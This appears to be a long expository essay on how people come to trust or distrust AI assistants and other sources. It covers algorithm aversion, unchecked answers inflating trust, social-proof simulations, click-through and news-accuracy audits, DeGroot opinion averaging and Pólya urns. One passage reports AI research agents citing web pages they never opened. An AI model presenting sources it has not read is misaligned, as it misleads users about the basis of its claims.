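People's reactions to algorithms depend on whether a task is objective or a matter of taste, and whether its purpose is practical or pleasurable, according to earlier research cited in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026). Difficulty may also matter. In two experiments on clinical decisions, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to evaluate advice from AI than from a human, which the paper attributes to greater caution. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less on difficult cases. These studies suggest where people will be wary of an algorithm, but they don't directly test whether the same error reduces trust more on one task than on another.

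The severity of an error doesn't explain why people sometimes lose more trust in machines than in humans. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model whose errors were smaller than their own, while the serious error in the river experiment reduced trust in the algorithm no more than trust in the expert. A large error may be easier to forgive if it is clearly an exception, whereas a series of moderate errors suggests that the source is generally unreliable.

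Confident wording should make an error more damaging to a source's credibility, at least for a listener who reasons well. For example, a listener might initially think a source is equally likely to be one of two types. A calibrated source is right 95% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure and 60% of the time when it claims to be 60% sure, while an uncalibrated source is right 70% of the time however sure it claims to be. If the source claims to be 95% sure and the listener finds out that it was wrong, the probability that it is calibrated falls from 0.5 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14. If it had claimed to be only 60% sure, the same error would raise the probability to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 0.57. A cautious source can therefore keep its credibility when it is wrong, but only if listeners see enough outcomes to learn how often its cautious claims are right. If they never discover the errors,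 confident wording doesn't damage a source's credibility in this way.

An error that no person would make may also damage trust more than an ordinary one. Dietvorst's participants expected the model to be better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake would contradict what they thought it did well. Such mistakes are easy to notice. If an assistant repeats a common misconception that its user holds, she probably won't notice the error, and if she learns of it later, she may forgive it because she would have said the same. By this reasoning, an assistant could lose more trust over a few absurd answers than over many plausible but wrong ones.

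In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing aversion and reports a small overall effect of 0.23. Giving people some control can keep them using an accurate source after it makes a mistake, but it could also keep them using a poor one.

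### When people blame one machine for another's error

People may also lose trust in sources that had nothing to do with an error. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are.

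After a dominant assistant makes an error, users may be less likely to switch to a rival assistant if the error lowers their trust in both. Suppose a user trusts her usual assistant at 0.80, a rival assistant at 0.75 and a human specialist at 0.65. An error by the usual assistant lowers her trust in it by 30%, to 0.56. If she blames only that assistant, she will switch to the rival. If she lowers her trust in both assistants by 30%, the rival falls to 0.525, still below her usual assistant. She will then turn to the specialist or, if none is available, stay with her usual assistant.

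A user who sees one assistant make an error can reasonably generalise to others to some extent, since different companies' models often give the same wrong answers. But if she assumes that all assistants fail alike, she has little reason to try a better one. Her disappointment then makes her trust assistants less in general, without helping a more accurate one displace the dominant one.

### When a strong reaction to errors helps

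A strong reaction to errors helps a listener notice when a dominant source has become less accurate. In an example with g still at 0.1 and l at 0.3, the dominant source's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, while a rival is right 80% of the time. The listener notices all errors by both. Her trust in the rival has settled at 0.57. Her trust in the dominant source starts at 0.75 and, on average, falls below 0.57 within three answers. If she instead gave equal weight to every answer in a record of 900 right and 100 wrong, she would need about 500 more answers before she trusted the rival more.

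The same reaction can drive her away from a source that is still better than its rival. Even if the dominant source is still right 90% of the time, one ordinary error lowers her trust to 0.525, below the rival's 0.57. She can't tell from one error whether the source has become worse or was unlucky. Reacting strongly makes sense if accuracy often changes and trying another source is easy. If accuracy is stable, she does better to judge the source by its longer record.

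If the dominant source's errors stay hidden, a strong reaction to errors hurts only those rivals whose errors people can see. The visibility of errors could also affect how much people trust the same AI assistant for different tasks. A programmer finds out quickly when the assistant's code doesn't run, but a student may never discover that its account of a war was wrong. The programmer might therefore trust the assistant less than the student does, even if it is more accurate about code than about history.

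## What happens to trust when answers are not checked

The student may never discover the assistant's mistake because her trust gives her little reason to check its answers. People who don't check a source's answers miss most of the errors that would lower their trust in it. In the hot stove examples, a user who overrated a source kept using it and eventually corrected her opinion of it, but only because she always found out whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, she can keep overrating the source however often she uses it.

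### How unchecked answers inflate trust

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is right 70% of the time and a user's trust in it is exactly 0.70. She checks answers in proportion to her doubt, so she checks 30 of the next 100, chosen at random, and counts every other answer as right. The assistant makes 30 errors and she finds nine of them, so it seems right 91% of the time. If she comes to trust it that much, she checks only nine of the next 100 answers and finds about three errors, so the assistant now seems right 97% of the time.

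In general, if her trust is T and the assistant's accuracy is p, she finds errors in a share (1 − T)(1 − p) of its answers. This is always less than the share she expected to be wrong, 1 − T, so her trust keeps rising towards 1 even if the assistant is usually wrong.

She could avoid this by leaving unchecked answers out of her tally. If nine checks turned up about three errors, she would still estimate an accuracy of around 70%. She would learn slowly, with only nine observations from 100 answers, but her estimate would not drift upwards. Whether trust grows without checking therefore depends largely on whether people count an answer that nothing has contradicted as a success or as no evidence.

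### A simulated population of users

In her simulation, Biswas assumes that an unchecked answer affects a user's trust less than a checked one, but tends to look better than it is. Overrating unchecked answers has only a small effect on trust by itself. Users of a poor AI system ended with an average trust of 0.534 if they had not observed its errors through checking, and 0.497 if they had.

Other people's behaviour had a much larger effect. The simulation has 400 users who face 100 tasks each, and those in a network can see whether their neighbours accept answers unchecked. Biswas adds "social proof" by making unchecked acceptance more attractive the more neighbours do it. Her measure of overreliance gives each unchecked acceptance a score of 1 if the answer was wrong, ½ if it was partly right and 0 if it was right. Every other choice scores 0. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, average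 overreliance was about 0.30 without social proof and 0.51 with it. At the strongest social proof setting, users checked 0.2% of answers, compared with 29% without it.

The shape of the network had little effect on overreliance, which stayed between 0.30 and 0.31 whether connections were random or concentrated on a few hubs. It rose to about 0.51 in both kinds of network once Biswas added social proof. Hubs had some influence when users adopted their neighbours' opinions instead of learning from outcomes, but giving the hubs low initial trust reduced overreliance only from 0.299 to 0.272.

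In this model, social proof changes what users do without first changing what they believe about the AI. A user can accept an answer unchecked because her colleagues do, even while thinking it may well be wrong. Correcting her estimate of the AI's accuracy would not remove that social pressure.

### When a population tips

Biswas also analyses a simpler version in which users either accept answers unchecked or are careful. Let u be the share who accept unchecked, s the strength of social proof, and c the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked. The population settles where

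u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The value of θ sets how consistently people choose the better option. Acceptance becomes more attractive as u rises, so the equation can have more than one solution.

With θ = 10, c = 0.3 and s = 0.6 (the strongest social proof in the simulation), the equation holds when u is about 0.07, 0.50 or 0.93. The solution at 0.50 is unstable, because a population that starts slightly above it moves up to 0.93 and one that starts slightly below it moves down to 0.07. Two groups of identical people could therefore end up with opposite habits because they started on different sides of 0.50.

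This happens only in a narrow range of c. The range ends where the curve on the right of the equation just touches the line u, which requires

θsu(1 − u) = 1

With these values, u is 0.21 or 0.79. Putting each back into the original equation gives c = 0.26 and c = 0.34. When c is below this range, about 96% or more of people accept answers unchecked, and when it is above, about 4% or fewer do.

Inside the range, a temporary change can have lasting effects. Suppose c is 0.3 and only 7% accept answers unchecked. If checking becomes harder for a while and c drops to 0.25, nearly everyone starts accepting answers unchecked. When c returns to 0.3, 93% still do, and c would have to exceed 0.34 to restore the habit of checking. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, would be a form of lock-in.

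The full simulation showed no hysteresis. At every level of social proof, populations that began with low trust ended in the same state as those that began with high trust, even when Biswas raised θ to 30. She attributes this to differences between users, to chance, and to how the advantage of being careful changes as users learn. The simulation therefore shows a strong shift towards unchecked use, but not lock-in. Overreliance stays high while social proof is strong and falls if social proof weakens. The model also has no rival AI system, so it can't show whether a more accurate newcomer would win.

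### When checking keeps a source honest

The quality of the AI is fixed in Biswas's simulation, but a company may take less care over its product if customers stop checking it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users can adopt the product every time, never adopt it, or check it and leave if it is unsafe. Some users check constantly at first and only occasionally after several good results, and the paper defines trust as this reduction in checking. Both developers and users copy strategies that do well.

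In the main example, each round of use brings the developer 4 units, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. If users never check, the developer earns 3.9 per round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. Users who check leave after one unsafe round, so over ten rounds an unsafe product earns an average of 0.39 per round from each of them. If everyone at least tries the product, safety is more profitable until about 89% of users have stopped checking. A small minority of checkers can thus protect everyone else, but each of them could save effort by leaving the checking to others.

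The outcome depends heavily on the cost of a check. When the cost was low, all the developers in the simulation came to make safe products. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less, developers took advantage, and users started checking more again. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe product was worth to the user, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users then abandoned them.

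Widespread use of unsafe products can also be stable if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety and an unsafe product is still better than none. This resembles a poor source staying dominant, although the model doesn't include developers competing for the same user. A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes the safe outcome stable even if nobody checks.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error. Safe products persisted at higher checking costs when users and developers experimented more, because experimentation kept several user strategies in use, including some that involved checking. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers still made safe products when 10% of choices were random, but nearly all had switched to unsafe products when only 1% were.

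The two models seem to differ on how much it would help to make checking easier. When Biswas cut the effort of checking to a quarter under strong social proof, the share of answers that users checked rose only from 4% to 12%. Users in her model are drawn to whatever their neighbours do, while users in Bashir and colleagues' model copy a strategy only because it benefits them. Neither model uses measurements of the effort that checking takes. Bashir and colleagues also assume that a check reveals whether the developer is making a safe product, whereas checking one AI answer usually reveals only whether that answer was right.

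### How often people open the sources

The best records of behaviour are of clicks on links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and they were more likely to end their browsing session when a summary appeared. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and for individual habits, but the study can't show that the summaries caused them. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources and reconstructed the pages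 by repeating the searches in April, so they may have missed some clicks.

People may open few sources even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students still gave most of the assistants average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5.

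Surveys give much higher figures. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) gives a figure of 4%, but that is a share of everyone surveyed, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. People may overstate how often they click, as the Reuters Institute warns, and may also behave differently with a chatbot than with a search summary.

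Clicking on a source is also different from checking a claim. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% told the Reuters Institute they do it for more detail, although chatbot users who click through were more likely than search users to mention verification. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found an average click rate of 5.5% on AI research reports that a language model rated high quality, and 3.8% on those it rated low quality. If people clicked mainly because they doubted a report, we would expect more clicks on the low-quality ones. People can also check an answer without clicking, for instance by running code or asking a colleague.

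Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted chatbots to provide sources, but some admitted that opening them felt like too much work. A polished result may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* examined nearly 10,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. The conversations don't show whether users checked the results elsewhere, for example by running a program.

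An assistant may cite a page it hasn't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tested five AI systems that search the web and write reports. Two that used OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30% of the pages they cited, depending on the system and the set of questions, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%. They cited mostly from search results, which may contain enough of a page to support a claim. But a user who sees a link can't assume the system has read the page.

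### How often the answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that they found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies.

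The share of answers with significant problems is not an error rate, and the journalists who assessed the answers worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences. The assistants had also improved. When the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's assessments with those from its earlier study, the share had fallen from 51% to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 results.

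Newer audits by other groups give very different figures. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four of them were right more than 90% of the time. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy fell by an average of 16% to 17%. It was lower still on questions containing a subtle false premise, ranging from 19% to 70%.

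The startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If so, a user who checks only answers that look doubtful would miss many mistakes. However, Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which may also make mistakes.

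In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 85.0% of the time. They note that the most widely used chatbot, ChatGPT, therefore ran on the least accurate of the leading models. This may be a case of entrenchment, but the test covered only recent BBC news. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, and some companies may have had better access to the BBC's website.

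Few users would notice such a gap from their own experience. Suppose a user checks 1% of the answers she gets from each model, and each check reveals whether the answer was right. Accuracy differs by 10.6 percentage points, so she would need more than 900 answers from each model before she could expect to find one more error by GPT-5 than by the other model. Even then, she could easily attribute the difference to chance.

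### What researchers still need to measure

Biswas lists quantities that would let researchers compare her model with real behaviour, including how often people check each kind of task, how much this depends on what they see others do, how much effort checking takes, and what it achieves. Nobody has measured the strength of social proof in the everyday use of AI assistants, although the shift in her simulation depends on it. The model also needs a measure of how trust changes when people accept an answer unchecked and when they check it. According to the Reuters Institute, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Unchecked use might have raised users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to use them.

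The studies of clicks didn't record whether the answers were right, and the audits didn't record what ordinary users would have checked. To learn how many errors users miss, researchers would need to record both accuracy and checking for the same answers. If an assistant makes 15 errors in 100 answers and a user checks five answers at random, she will typically find one error or none. If she can tell which answers are suspicious, the same five checks could uncover five errors. A low rate of checking could therefore be a serious problem or fairly efficient, depending on how well people choose what to check.

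## How one prominent source can outweigh a whole network

People who don't check a report themselves may still hear what others think of it. Pooling those opinions can correct individual mistakes if each opinion is based on separate evidence. But many of the opinions may come from a single hub, a member whom a large share of the network listens to directly. The hub's mistakes can then survive no matter how many people join the discussion.

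### Averaging opinions in a star network

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people combine opinions. Everyone starts with an estimate of an unknown number. In each round, each person replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she listens to. Her weights add up to one and stay the same in every round. They describe how much she relies on each person, whether or not that person deserves it.

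If every opinion can eventually reach everyone and the estimates don't cycle forever, the group converges on a single estimate, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's influence is the weight of her starting estimate in that average.

The simplest network with a hub is a star. Each member puts weight w on the hub and the rest on herself, while the hub puts a total weight of h on the members and the rest on itself. A person's influence comes from the influence of those who listen to her, multiplied by how closely they listen. The hub's influence s therefore satisfies

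s = (1 − h)s + w(1 − s)

The first term comes from the hub's weight on itself and the second from the members, who share the remaining influence. Solving for s gives

s = w / (w + h)

In this formula, the hub's influence does not depend on the number of members. For example, if w is 0.3 and h is 0.1, the hub's influence is 0.75, so its starting estimate counts three times as much as all the members' estimates combined.

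Suppose the true value is 0, the members' estimates average 0, and the hub starts at 10. After one round, the members average 3 and the hub is at 9. After two rounds, they are at 4.8 and 8.4. The gap between them shrinks by 40% each round, and everyone ends at 7.5. More members would make the starting average more reliable, but everyone would still end up with three-quarters of the hub's error.

The hub's long-run influence depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so it can dominate even when members give it little weight, as long as it gives them even less. If members put 3% of their weight on the hub and the hub put 1% on them, its influence would still be 0.75, though agreement would take longer.

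### When a large crowd reaches the truth

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) study DeGroot averaging in societies where people's starting estimates are noisy but independent and correct on average. They prove that the final opinion approaches the truth as the society grows if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero.

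For example, suppose each starting estimate has a typical error of 10, measured as a standard deviation. If 10,000 people all give one another equal weight, the typical error of their shared opinion is 0.1. In the star above, it is 7.5, and it would still be 7.5 with a million people.

A society can fail this condition without ending up far from the truth. When connections run both ways and people weight all their connections equally, each person's influence equals their share of the network's connections. Suppose everyone has 20 connections, one of which is to the same hub. The hub's influence is then about 1/21, or 5%, however large the network is. Its error never averages out completely, but only about a twentieth of it reaches the others.

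A group of sources can also block learning. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some minimum share of attention, directly or through other people. If a group of limited size stays prominent as the society grows, the society never becomes fully accurate. Suppose five newspapers replace the hub in the star, split its weight equally, and give their readers as little weight as the hub did. Together they have 75% of the influence. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the final opinion falls from 7.5 to 3.4, but if all five print the same agency story, it stays at 7.5.

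A person can dominate without being a hub. Golub and Jackson describe a line in which each person listens mainly to the one before her. If each person puts 90% of her weight on the one before her and 10% on the one after, the first person in a long line has 89% of the influence, although only one other person listens to her directly. This influence builds over time, since in a line of 1,000 people the first person's opinion takes 999 rounds to reach the last.

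Real discussions often end long before everyone agrees, so *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) studies what happens after a limited number of rounds. It finds that a crowd can stay accurate in the short run and fail in the long run, or the reverse. A star network fails quickly because, with the weights above, the hub's starting estimate accounts for about 30% of the average opinion after one round and 48% after two.

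Bullo and colleagues also consider networks where newcomers prefer to connect to people who already have many connections. If a person's chance of attracting a newcomer rises in proportion to her existing connections, even the largest hub's influence shrinks to zero as the network grows. If that chance rises faster than proportionally, the crowd can lose its accuracy.

How quickly people agree is a poor guide to whether they are right. Golub and Jackson point out that people agree immediately whether they all listen to one person or all give one another's opinions equal weight.

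### Repeated evidence and stubborn people

The first round of averaging can follow Bayes' rule, provided each person weights independent opinions by their precision. After that, the opinions are no longer independent. In the star, the members move from 0 to 3 only because they have heard the hub. When the hub hears them in the second round, it treats their shift toward its own opinion as new evidence and moves from 9 to 8.4. If it had heard their original opinions, it would have moved to 8.1.

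In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel used the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. A person who knew where every opinion came from could correct for the repetition, but this is difficult in practice. Golub and Jackson cite experiments in which people had trouble with repeated information, and with information of uncertain origin, even in networks of three people.

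A hub can also mislead people who see results instead of exchanging opinions. In Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal's 1998 model, people choose between options and see how the choices turn out for themselves and their neighbours. Everyone also watches a small group called the royal family. If the royal family has bad luck with the best option, the whole population may abandon that option.

The hot stove effect can extend from one person to a population. In the earlier illustration, a new source was right 80% of the time and the usual source 70%, and users started with a prior equivalent to seeing the new source give four right answers and one wrong one. Now suppose everyone tries the new source once and also sees the results of two neighbours and a royal family of five that everyone observes. If only two of the five get right answers, even someone who got a right answer, along with both her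 neighbours, estimates the new source's accuracy at 9/13, or 0.69, just below the usual source's 70%. Everyone therefore returns to the usual source, and nobody produces more evidence about the new one.

The chance that two or fewer of the five get right answers is about 6%. Without a royal family, some people would still leave after their own bad luck, but others would stay, and their neighbours could see the results.

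Stubborn people are useful in Bala and Goyal's model. As Golub and Jackson explain, the population finds the best option if each option has someone confident enough to keep choosing it, and if chains of observers link everyone to these people. Everyone eventually learns from their results what each option is worth. In DeGroot averaging, a stubborn person contributes only her opinion, and everyone else's opinion moves towards it. If the hub in the star ignores its members completely, h is zero and its influence is 1.

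Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Ali ParandehGheibi studied a milder case in 2010. In their model, people meet in pairs and usually settle on the average of their beliefs, but some "forceful" people change others' minds while rarely changing their own. As long as the forceful people sometimes learn from others, everyone comes to agree, but the forceful people can pull the shared belief towards their own views.

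### When influence or accuracy changes the weights

In DeGroot's model the weights are fixed, so a more accurate newcomer can't earn more weight. Suppose a second hub joins the star, members shift 1% of their weight from themselves to it, and it listens to them as much as the first hub does. The newcomer ends up with 2% of the influence and the first hub with 73%, whichever is more accurate.

The DeGroot–Friedkin model lets weights change as a group discusses one issue after another. It is based on an idea of the sociologist Noah Friedkin, that people become more confident in their own opinions when they see that they have influenced others. A person's weight on herself for each new issue equals her influence on the last one. In a large star, each ordinary member has very little influence, so she soon puts almost all her weight on the hub. If the hub's influence on the last issue was x, it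 puts x on itself and 1 − x on the members. Setting w to 1 and h to 1 − x in the star formula gives its next influence:

1 / (2 − x)

A hub that starts with almost no confidence in itself has an influence of 1/2 on the first issue, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on towards 1, where it alone would determine the group's opinion. This happens regardless of how accurate the hub's opinions are.

The outcome is less extreme if members also listen to one another. Suppose each member of a large group gives two-thirds of her attention to the hub and spreads the rest evenly among the other members. By the same calculation, the hub's influence settles at two-thirds. More generally, it settles at the share of attention the members give it.

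A natural remedy is to let trust depend on accuracy. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, models a group that discusses many topics and learns the truth after each one. People then add a fixed amount to the weight they give anyone whose opinion was close enough to the truth. If everyone's starting opinions are correct on average, large groups learn to reach accurate conclusions. If some people are biased, the group usually settles on a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, which can be far from the truth if enough people are biased.

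A biased person can earn more weight than an unbiased one by being close to the truth more often. Suppose the truth is 0 and anyone within 3 of it earns more weight. Unbiased people have a typical error of 10, so they qualify on 24% of topics. Biased people are 2 too high on average but typically vary by only 2 around that, so they qualify on 69%. In a large group with equal numbers of each, the biased people end up with about 74% of the weight, and the group's conclusion is off by 1.5. If everyone ignored the biased people, the unbiased people's errors would almost cancel out.

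Rewarding closeness to the truth is reasonable when a person wants the best single adviser. It works less well for a large group, where random errors cancel but shared bias doesn't. And if people judge accuracy by the opinions everyone holds at the end of a discussion, after the group has agreed, they can't tell who was right at the start.

### Testing networks with people

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared stars with networks in which everyone had the same number of connections. They ran 13 trials, each with one 40-person network of each kind. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. They first answered alone, then saw the average answer of their connections and revised their own answer twice. In the star, everyone except the hub saw only the hub's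 answer. Participants earned more for accurate answers and knew nothing about the shape of their network.

The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of people's first answers to each question. In the equal networks, the average error of the group's mean answer fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with improvement in 12 of the 13 trials. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, so they had more influence on the others. In control groups, where people revised without seeing anyone else's answer, the error barely changed.

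The star networks showed no reliable improvement on average. When the hub's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The researchers had chosen the hubs at random, and the hubs pulled in the right direction on 30 of 57 questions, which is close to chance. Becker (2018), in a dissertation also called *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports a correlation of 0.92 between how far the hub's first answer was from the group's and how far the group then moved.

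The weights people used show why the hub mattered so much after only two revisions. Most participants moved part of the way towards what they saw, keeping an average of 63% of the weight on their own answer in the first revision and 74% in the second. If the hub and members of a star network all used these average weights, the hub's first answer would make up about 44% of the members' final average.

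*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models people who answer in order, each seeing some earlier answers, so early answers can dominate even without a hub. The model assumes that people treat every earlier answer as though it rested only on that person's own evidence. If everyone sees all the earlier answers, the third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person's answer. The fifth person counts the first person's evidence eight times, the second's four times, the third's twice, and the fourth's and her own once each. However long the line becomes, the first person's evidence makes up half of the total each later person counts.

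In a network with fewer connections, people count early evidence less often. Dasaratha and He tested this with 260 networks of 40 people, who each guessed which of two possibilities was true using their own evidence and any earlier guesses they could see. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in half of the networks and a 75% chance in the other half. Among the last eight people in each network, seeing others' guesses raised accuracy by 12.6% in the sparse networks and 5.7% in the dense ones, compared with people who saw none (p = 0.024 for the difference). Averaged over all 40 people, accuracy was about the same in both, because people near the start did better in the dense networks.

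Both experiments show that a person's position in a network can give her influence she hasn't earned through accuracy. Neither tests learned trust directly, because the researchers assigned the connections and participants couldn't choose new ones after seeing who had done well.

### When an accurate hub helps

People often listen to a hub because it knows more than they do, and an accurate enough hub can improve the group's conclusion. Golub and Jackson warn against giving too much attention to a few pundits, except when those pundits have better information than everyone else combined.

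Being more accurate than a typical member is not enough. Let E be the hub's typical error and C the error of the members' average before anyone talks. If the two errors are independent and the hub is unbiased, the squared error of the final opinion is

s²E² + (1 − s)²C²

The hub improves on the members' average if this is less than C², which requires

E² < C²(2 − s)/s

A hub with an influence of 0.75 helps only if its error is less than about 1.3 times that of the members' average. With 20 unbiased members whose individual errors are typically 10, their average has an error of 2.2, so the hub's error must be below 2.9. With 1,000 members, the average has an error of 0.32, so the hub's error must be below 0.41, which would make it about 25 times as accurate as a typical member.

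Now suppose the hub's error is 2 and there are 1,000 members. Each member is right to trust the hub far more than any single neighbour. Yet the group ends up with an error of 1.5, nearly five times that of the members' original average. That average is more accurate than the hub, but nobody can consult it unless someone collects the members' estimates before the hub influences them.

The comparison changes when members share a bias. If all 1,000 members have a bias of 5 in the same direction, their average has an error of about 5, and a hub with an error below 6.5 would help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of concentrating influence depends on what people believe at the start, so the shape of a network alone doesn't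 determine whether social influence helps.

A hub may also be more useful for collecting information than for judging it. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* points out that when messages have to pass through a few central people, at least one of them will almost certainly see all the critical information. It also notes that earlier research found this arrangement worsened group judgments, since the central people can become a bottleneck.

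Groups could limit the damage from a poorly informed hub if people said how sure they were. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) models people who share their confidence along with their opinions, so a person's influence depends on both her position and the quality of her evidence. When beliefs follow a bell curve and people start with no other information, influence is proportional to centrality multiplied by the precision of the evidence. A hub with nine times a member's centrality but a third of her precision would have three times that member's influence. People in this model still mistake repetition for new evidence, and they take stated confidence at face value, so a hub that exaggerated its precision would gain influence.

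An outsider can't estimate how much a hub helps its listeners without knowing how its errors relate to theirs. The formula above treats these errors as independent, which would be wrong for a newspaper that repeats its readers' misconceptions or an AI assistant trained on its users' writing. If the hub has a bias of 5 in the same direction as its listeners, listening to it cannot remove their shared error, however precise its reports are.

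## How early popularity attracts further attention

Most real sources have to build an audience, unlike the hub in a star network, which has one from the start. It is often easier for a source to attract users when it already has many. A person may choose it because her friends use it, because it came with her phone, or because its developers have improved it by studying earlier users. Of these, only the developers' improvements can make the source more accurate. Popularity is separate from trust, so two sources that everybody trusts equally can still end up with audiences of very different sizes.

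In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described a version of this in science. When a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, or write a paper together, the famous one usually gets most of the credit. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. He thought it was unfair to individuals but had some benefit for science, because researchers can't read everything and a well-known name helps them decide what to read. That benefit depends on whether the scientist became famous for good work.

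### The Pólya urn

In 1923, the mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya introduced a model that shows how far apart in popularity two equally good sources can end up by chance alone. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. The colours can also stand for two sources, and each draw for a new user who copies a randomly chosen earlier user.

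The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two blacks is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so after 100 draws, three reds are as likely as 50 or 97. In the long run red's share settles at some value, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Now suppose red leads by 9 balls to 1. The next draw is red with probability 0.9, so red's expected share after it is

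0.9 × 10/11 + 0.1 × 9/11 = 0.9

Red's expected share stays the same after every draw, so its expected final share is 90%. The actual share can differ, but black has only a 1 in 512 chance of finishing ahead. If red led by 900 balls to 100, its final share would very probably be between 88% and 92%. Early draws affect the final share much more than later ones because each new ball is a smaller part of the total than the one before.

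In this urn model, people choose a source in proportion to its popularity. They might respond more strongly if, for instance, a website lists the most popular source first and most visitors click on the top item. Suppose instead that the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. If red leads by 9 balls to 1, its chance on the next draw is 81/82, or about 99%. Starting from one ball of each colour, there is a 54% chance that every later draw matches the first.

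*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general condition for such an outcome. Let W(x) be the weight that a colour gets when it has x balls. One colour eventually gets every draw if the sum

1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + …

is finite. It is finite when W(x) is x², but not when W(x) is x, as in the original urn. If people respond less than proportionally, early leads tend to disappear. With W(x) equal to the square root of x, a colour leading by 9 to 1 has only a 75% chance on the next draw, so its share tends to fall. *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) describes the same contrast: feedback that weakens as a colour grows tends to even out the shares, while feedback that strengthens tends to magnify differences.

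### When a better source prevails

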